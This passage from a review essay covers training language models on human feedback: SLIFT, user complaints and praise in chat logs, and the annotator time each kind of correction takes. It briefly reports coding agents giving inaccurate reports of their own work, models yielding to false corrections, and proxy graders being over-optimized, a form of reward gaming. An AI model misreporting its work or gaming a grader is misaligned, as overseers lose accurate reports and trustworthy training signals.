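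For Fix points, SLIFT trains a small set of added weights by self-distillation, with this loss at each token:

Loss = KL( *G* ‖ *H* ) + 0.5 × KL( *G* ‖ *B* )

*G* is the trained model's next-token probabilities. *H* is the original model's probabilities when it can see the Fix points, and *B* is its probabilities when it can't. The second term discourages other changes, much like the extra terms in C3PO. For Spec points, a second set of added weights learns to read the finished answer and output either "KEEP" or a list of the refinements still missing. If it lists any, the first model revises its answer once.

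Li and colleagues trained two models on 15,000 pieces of feedback from WildChat users. Their baselines included fine-tuning on answers the model revised using the feedback, DPO with the original answers as the rejected ones, and Buening and colleagues' method.

| Training | Qwen3-8B: IFEval | Qwen3-8B: AlpacaEval | Ministral 3 14B: IFEval | Ministral 3 14B: AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 | 44.5 | 65.9 | 63.8 |
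| Fine-tuning on revised answers | 81.8 | 43.4 | 64.7 | 62.5 |
| DPO | 82.0 | 43.8 | 65.0 | 62.9 |
| Self-distillation on the whole reply | 79.8 | 41.8 | 63.5 | 60.8 |
| SLIFT, Fix only | 84.4 | 47.0 | 67.3 | 64.3 |
| SLIFT, Fix and Spec | 86.4 | 47.7 | 69.7 | 66.4 |

All three baselines left both models worse than before. The Fix-only row is the fairest comparison with them, because full SLIFT can also revise some of its answers during the test. Separating the feedback still helps in that comparison, though Ministral gains only 0.4 points on AlpacaEval over no training.

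The fourth row contradicts Buening and colleagues' finding that the same method raised Qwen3-8B's scores on both tests. Li and colleagues used a different selection of WildChat conversations and trained only a small set of added weights, and either difference could have affected the result. It is hard to say how reliably training on unsorted replies works until someone runs both methods on the same data.

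Removing parts of SLIFT shows where errors of scope lower scores. When Ministral learned Spec points as default behavior, its score on each test fell by about two points. When the second set of weights was trained without any "KEEP" examples, the IFEval score fell from 69.7 to 57.6, well below the untrained model, probably because the model kept revising answers that already followed the instructions.

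SLIFT also improved both models when a language model played the user, raising their average scores on a set of new tasks from 49.2 to 55.9 and from 49.8 to 53.2. Retrieving old conversations or keeping them in a memory system lowered the averages, sometimes slightly and sometimes by several points. But simulated users are unusually helpful, so experiments with them probably make learning from feedback look easier than it is. A judge model rated 97% of their first comments as relevant, specific, actionable and clear about the problem, compared with 50% of real users' comments.

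*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* describes another way to handle personal preferences, which is to train with a reward model that takes the user's long-term history as input. An answer can then score highly for one user without the chatbot being trained to give it to everyone.

### Who complains, and who is right

Users can give feedback only if they continue the conversation. Conversations in LMSYS average two turns, but those in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues' program found feedback average 5.5. Buening and colleagues left out about 6,000 of 20,000 conversations because the user never replied. Presumably some of those users had what they needed and others had given up. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, messages expressing frustration were among the strongest signs that a user would not continue, so the most dissatisfied users may leave the fewest corrections.

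A user who doesn't mention an error doesn't necessarily approve of the answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite a sample of 100 conversations with a 2019 chatbot that contained 48 labelled errors but only 11 instances of feedback. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) uses 107 conversations in which users marked the ChatGPT answers that dissatisfied them, because a user's next message may not show dissatisfaction. The tone of a message may not reveal an error either. When users were dealing with a coding agent's inaccurate report of its own work, *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* classed 40% of their messages as dissatisfied and 51% as neutral.

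Praise is also a poor guide. Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 8,400 examples of praised answers, and GPT-4 preferred its answers to the original model's 78% of the time. Training on the same number of random chats gave 75%, so most of the benefit came from learning to chat. Liu and colleagues found that requests leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users thanked models for answering requests the models should have refused.

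The labels don't record whether the user was right. One ChatGPT user in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* disputed an answer because a friend had scored 84 out of 100. Models sometimes accept false corrections in conversation, and training on those corrections could pass the mistake on to other users. SLIFT can discard a comment that conflicts with the request, but the model that decides is given only the request and the comment, so it has no outside evidence that a "corrected" fact is true. Developers can check some corrections independently, for example by rerunning a build.

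## What each kind of correction costs in human effort

Users correct chatbots for free, but corrections written for training take a teacher's, annotator's or expert's time. A trainer choosing between kinds of correction needs to know how much each one teaches per hour of that person's time. Suppose an hour spent writing reasons raises the airline agent's success rate by 6 points, and an hour spent writing corrected actions raises it by 4. Reasons are the better use of the hour, even if a single corrected action teaches more than a single reason.

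Few studies measure how much human effort each kind of correction takes. Classroom experiments usually give every group the same amount of lesson time, which for spoken correction is close to equal teacher time. In the New Zealand experiment, the recast and explanation classes each had an hour with the same researcher, so the explanation class also gained more per minute. For essays, equal lesson time doesn't measure teacher effort, because teachers do the marking outside the lesson. Most model-training experiments use critiques from other models, which take almost no human time. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey, notes that forms of feedback differ in cost as well as detail, and calls the research on them fragmented.

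### Marking errors or correcting them

*Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) is one of the few direct comparisons, and it covers machine translation. Ten people, mostly translation students, worked on a program's German translations of TED talks. They rewrote some sentences and only highlighted the wrong words in others. Rewriting took about five times as long as highlighting.

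The researchers then trained the translation program on about 1,000 sentences of each kind. TER measures how much editing a translation needs to match a reference translation, so lower is better. BLEU and METEOR measure similarity to the reference.

| Training data | TER | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 23.9 | 42.7 |
| All corrections | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.7 |
| All markings | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.2 |
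| One fifth of the corrections | 57.9 | 24.1 | 44.2 |

The last two rows represent about the same amount of human time. Markings did better on two measures and equally well on the third. The differences are small, though, and the program was an older type than today's language models. Markings also became more efficient only after about five and a half hours of annotation.

Annotators probably wasted some of the time they spent rewriting. They left 273 sentences (about a quarter) untouched when highlighting errors but only 3 when rewriting, and some of the translations they rewrote were already good. However, highlighting can't show that a word is missing or that the word order is wrong, and annotators agreed less about what to highlight than about what to rewrite.

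Brown and colleagues pooled studies of written correction and found that marking an error, giving the right form and explaining the rule had similar effects on students. If that is right, teachers should usually choose whichever is quickest. Marking is probably quickest for an awkward sentence, but in "Yesterday I visit my sister", writing "visited" takes hardly any longer than underlining "visit".

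### How long a reason takes

Estimates of how much extra effort it takes to add a reason vary widely. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to compare two long answers to a difficult question about a document. Choosing the better answer took 419 seconds on average. When annotators also highlighted what they liked and disliked and ticked reasons from a list, the task took 455 seconds, or 9% longer.

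A model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each rewrite provided a worse and a better version to train on. Human judges gave the resulting model an Elo rating of 1634, compared with 1465 for a model trained only on the annotators' choices. On the Elo scale, which is also used in chess, a gap of this size means winning about 73% of comparisons. The true gap could plausibly be from 4 to 247 points. A model trained on the rewrites still scored 1620 when it had only as many training pairs as the choice-only model, so the number of pairs doesn't explain the gap.

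In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), by contrast, people took about 57 seconds to judge an item and another 4.6 to 5.1 minutes to explain their judgment aloud afterwards. Their explanations covered the conversation and the responses as well as the decision. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators had already spent about seven minutes on the task and mostly ticked boxes. A short reason seems to add little time if the person records it while reading, but a full account afterwards adds several minutes.

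Short reasons may be enough for training. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, a small judge model learned more from one or two human sentences than from much longer criteria written by a strong model. But even short comments take time because the annotator has to read the work first. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), annotators took a median of 82 seconds per example, and their comments averaged 56.5 characters, or about ten words.

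The effort needed to correct an answer depends on how much of it is wrong. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes people correcting a program's grammatical analysis of medieval Latin and retraining the program after each round. The time per sentence fell from 2.57 minutes in the first round to 0.50 in the ninth, as the share of words needing correction fell from 54% to between 14% and 18%. Corrected answers therefore take the most effort when the model is weak and most needs correction.

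### The cost of checking the work

Writing time is only part of the effort a correction takes, because several people may work on it. For *HelpSteer3*, a public dataset of comments and edits, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited more than 7,000 annotators to comment on model answers in 2 to 10 sentences. Three to five people commented on each answer, and the researchers kept the comments from the three who agreed most about how helpful the answer was. A separate group then edited some of the answers using those comments, so each edited answer took the work of at least four people. The paper doesn't report how long each comment took to write.

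Early on, many editors ignored the comments and made the changes they preferred. The researchers inspected disagreements and found that the commenters were right much more often than the editors. They think this was because editors have to fix any serious problem they find, while commenters only have to mention it. A corrected answer can therefore take more effort than a comment and still be less reliable, unless the trainer pays editors in a way that rewards major changes.

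### A comparison with assumed times

Suppose a verdict takes 10 seconds, a two-sentence reason takes 1 minute, and a corrected answer takes 5 minutes. The table shows how many of each a person can write in an hour, and how much each must teach, relative to a verdict, to be worth the time it takes. The last two columns add 2 minutes to each for reading the model's output.

| Correction | Per hour, writing only | Gain needed | Per hour, with reading | Gain needed |
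|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 360 | 1 | 28 | 1 |
| Reason | 60 | 6 | 20 | 1.4 |
| Corrected answer | 12 | 30 | 9 | 3.2 |

If the person has already read the output, or can judge it at a glance, a corrected answer has to teach 30 times as much as a verdict to justify the extra effort. That drops to about 3 times if every correction requires 2 minutes of reading. So it rarely makes sense to ask an expert for only a verdict on a long output.

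In the pooled studies of computer-based lessons, giving the right answer had about 6 times the effect of a verdict, and elaborated feedback had about 10 times the effect. By those figures, elaborated feedback would be worth the extra effort whether or not reading time is counted, but giving the right answer would be worth it only if reading time is counted. The ratios are very rough because the effect of verdicts was close to zero, so a small change in that effect would change the ratios a lot.

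In the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, critiques taught more than flagged corrections of the same mistakes. On the assumed times, critiques would also take a fifth as long to write, so a model's trainer may not have to choose between the feedback that teaches more and the feedback that is quicker to write. But the critiques may have included the right action. If they did, a person would need 6 minutes to write both the reason and the action, which is longer than writing the correction alone.

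The table also assumes that twice as many corrections teach twice as much, which overstates the value of adding more low-effort corrections. In the translation experiment, five times as many corrections produced only 1.3 to 3.5 times the improvement, depending on the measure. If learning grows with the square root of the number of corrections, then, ignoring reading time, a set of reasons would need to teach 2.4 times as much as an equally large set of verdicts to justify the extra effort, and a set of corrected answers 5.5 times as much. This makes high-effort corrections easier to justify, especially when the trainer already has many low-effort ones.

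### When telling beats showing

Giving a reason takes a minute only if the person can put the rule into words. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) studied when putting a rule into words is worth the effort. In their first experiment, 208 pairs of people played a game in which one person, the learner, collected colored shapes. Some shapes earned a point and others lost one, according to a rule the learner didn't know. The other person, the teacher, could see the values. After each of ten rounds, the teacher either sent the learner a message or replayed the round while the learner watched.

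Learners who received messages understood the rules better, especially complex rules, such as one that made filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes valuable. Those who watched demonstrations tended to settle on a rule that was too simple. For example, someone who sees a teacher collect mostly triangles may conclude that all triangles are good. Like a corrected answer, a demonstration shows the right behavior but leaves the learner to work out the rule.

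The second experiment, with 284 pairs, tested why messages worked. The researchers hid the shapes and colors from some teachers, who could still see which objects were valuable but not what those objects had in common. Hiding these features made teachers who wrote messages write more but teach less, and it made no difference to teachers who gave demonstrations.

Players also rated how difficult the game was. With the harder of the two rules, teachers found demonstrating easy, but their learners found the game hard. Both players found messages easy when the teacher could see the features and hard when the teacher couldn't. In a similar experiment, reported in *Show or Tell?* (2020), many teachers immediately named the most valuable objects in their messages but mentioned the worthless ones late or not at all, because they had to guess what the learner was missing.

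A reviewer who can see that the airline agent's booking was wrong but can't see the fare rules is like a teacher who can't see the shapes. Giving the reviewer those rules should save time and improve the critique. Showing the correct answer was easy for the teacher in this game because a demonstration took only a few seconds, but rewriting a long report could take an hour.

### Using expert comments to train a grader

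*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence on how much expert comments can achieve. It covers tasks that have no answer key, where experts can judge outputs but not as fast as models produce them. In one setting, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word short stories, and in the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for AI alignment research. A stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert, writing a detailed critique of each output and then scoring it from 0 to 100.

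The expert graded only a small share of the outputs. A proxy grader, based on the same model as the writer, learned from the expert's critiques and supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning. This works until the writer produces outputs that the proxy rates highly and the expert doesn't, which researchers call over-optimization. The trainer then collects new expert critiques of the writer's latest outputs, updates the proxy and continues training.

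Ye and Benton measured success by the performance gap recovered:

Gap recovered = (score after training − score before) / (best score − score before)

Training with the expert grading every output produced the best scores, raising the stories' scores by 39 points and the plans' by 18. The table shows how much of that improvement each method achieved and how many fewer expert critiques it needed.

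| How the proxy used the expert's comments | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 39% |
| In its context | Up to 35%, 50 times fewer | Up to 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning | About 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |

With more data, fine-tuning also recovered the whole gap for stories, but it then needed only 3 times fewer critiques than full expert grading.

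Putting comments in the proxy's context helped with stories but not with experiment plans, where a proxy given no comments did about as well. In the main version, a model turned ten graded examples into marking instructions for the proxy, but the whole process used about 3,000 expert gradings for stories, mostly to choose between sets of instructions and check for over-optimization.

The comments mattered more than the scores. A proxy trained only on the expert's scores was over-optimized within 200 training steps after every update, even with as much data as the largest fine-tuning run. A proxy trained on the comments alone did as well as one trained on both. However, the score-only proxy also had to give a score without first writing out its reasoning, which may explain part of its weakness. A fairer test would train a proxy to reason before scoring but show it only the expert's scores.

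Ye and Benton also tried to choose the most useful outputs for the expert to comment on, either those that the proxy graded inconsistently or those on which it disagreed most with the expert. Neither method improved the proxy's agreement with the expert more than choosing at random. They tested this only with comments put in the proxy's context and a pool of about 100 outputs, so careful selection could still help with fine-tuning.

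These savings are measured in critiques, not minutes. If 3,000 gradings is 50 times fewer than full expert grading, full grading takes 150,000, and 20 times fewer is about 7,500. At ten minutes per story, one person would need 1,250 hours, or about 31 working weeks, to critique that many. If giving only a score took five minutes, most of it spent reading, needing 20 times fewer critiques would reduce the total time only 10-fold. The experiment also covered just two tasks, with one or two training runs per method, and human experts may be less consistent than a model.

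### Turning one sentence into many examples

The proxy saves effort by applying what it learns from comments to outputs the expert never sees. C3PO saves effort by having a model turn one human sentence into a training set. *Memento No More* (Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea to train agents that look up information and use software tools.

In this method, a person studies the agent's attempts, identifies a common type of mistake and writes a hint for avoiding it. A script or another model finds every step where the agent made that mistake and adds the hint there. Self-distillation then trains the hints into the agent's weights. After three rounds on one set of tasks, the agent solved more than the 96.9% solved by an untrained copy that had instructions for the type of task in its context. The questions came from 100 templates, so this was a fairly easy test of transfer.

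Suppose a hint takes 20 minutes, including the time spent studying the agent's attempts. That is far longer than the minute assumed for a reason, but a person writes only one hint per type of mistake. If a hint teaches as much as a separate reason for every case, it saves time once the mistake has occurred more than 20 times. Compared with corrected answers that take five minutes each, it saves time from the fifth case onward. An airline that handles thousands of bookings should therefore write hints for its agent's common mistakes and correct the rare ones individually.

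Expansion can also reduce the human effort that verdicts require. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model can learn from far fewer human choices if the trainer keeps updating both the model and its grader as the choices arrive. Reasons still have an advantage when a rule covers many cases, because the person can state the rule instead of leaving the grader to infer it from a series of choices.

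When a model expands a correction into training examples, most of the human effort goes into checking them. Suppose a sentence that takes one minute to write becomes 100 examples, and someone spends 30 seconds on each of 20 of them. The checking takes ten minutes, ten times as long as the writing. Skipping it is risky because a mistake in the sentence, such as writing "economy" instead of "basic economy", affects every example. The most useful examples to check are probably those near the edge of the correction's scope, such as a request to change an ordinary economy ticket.
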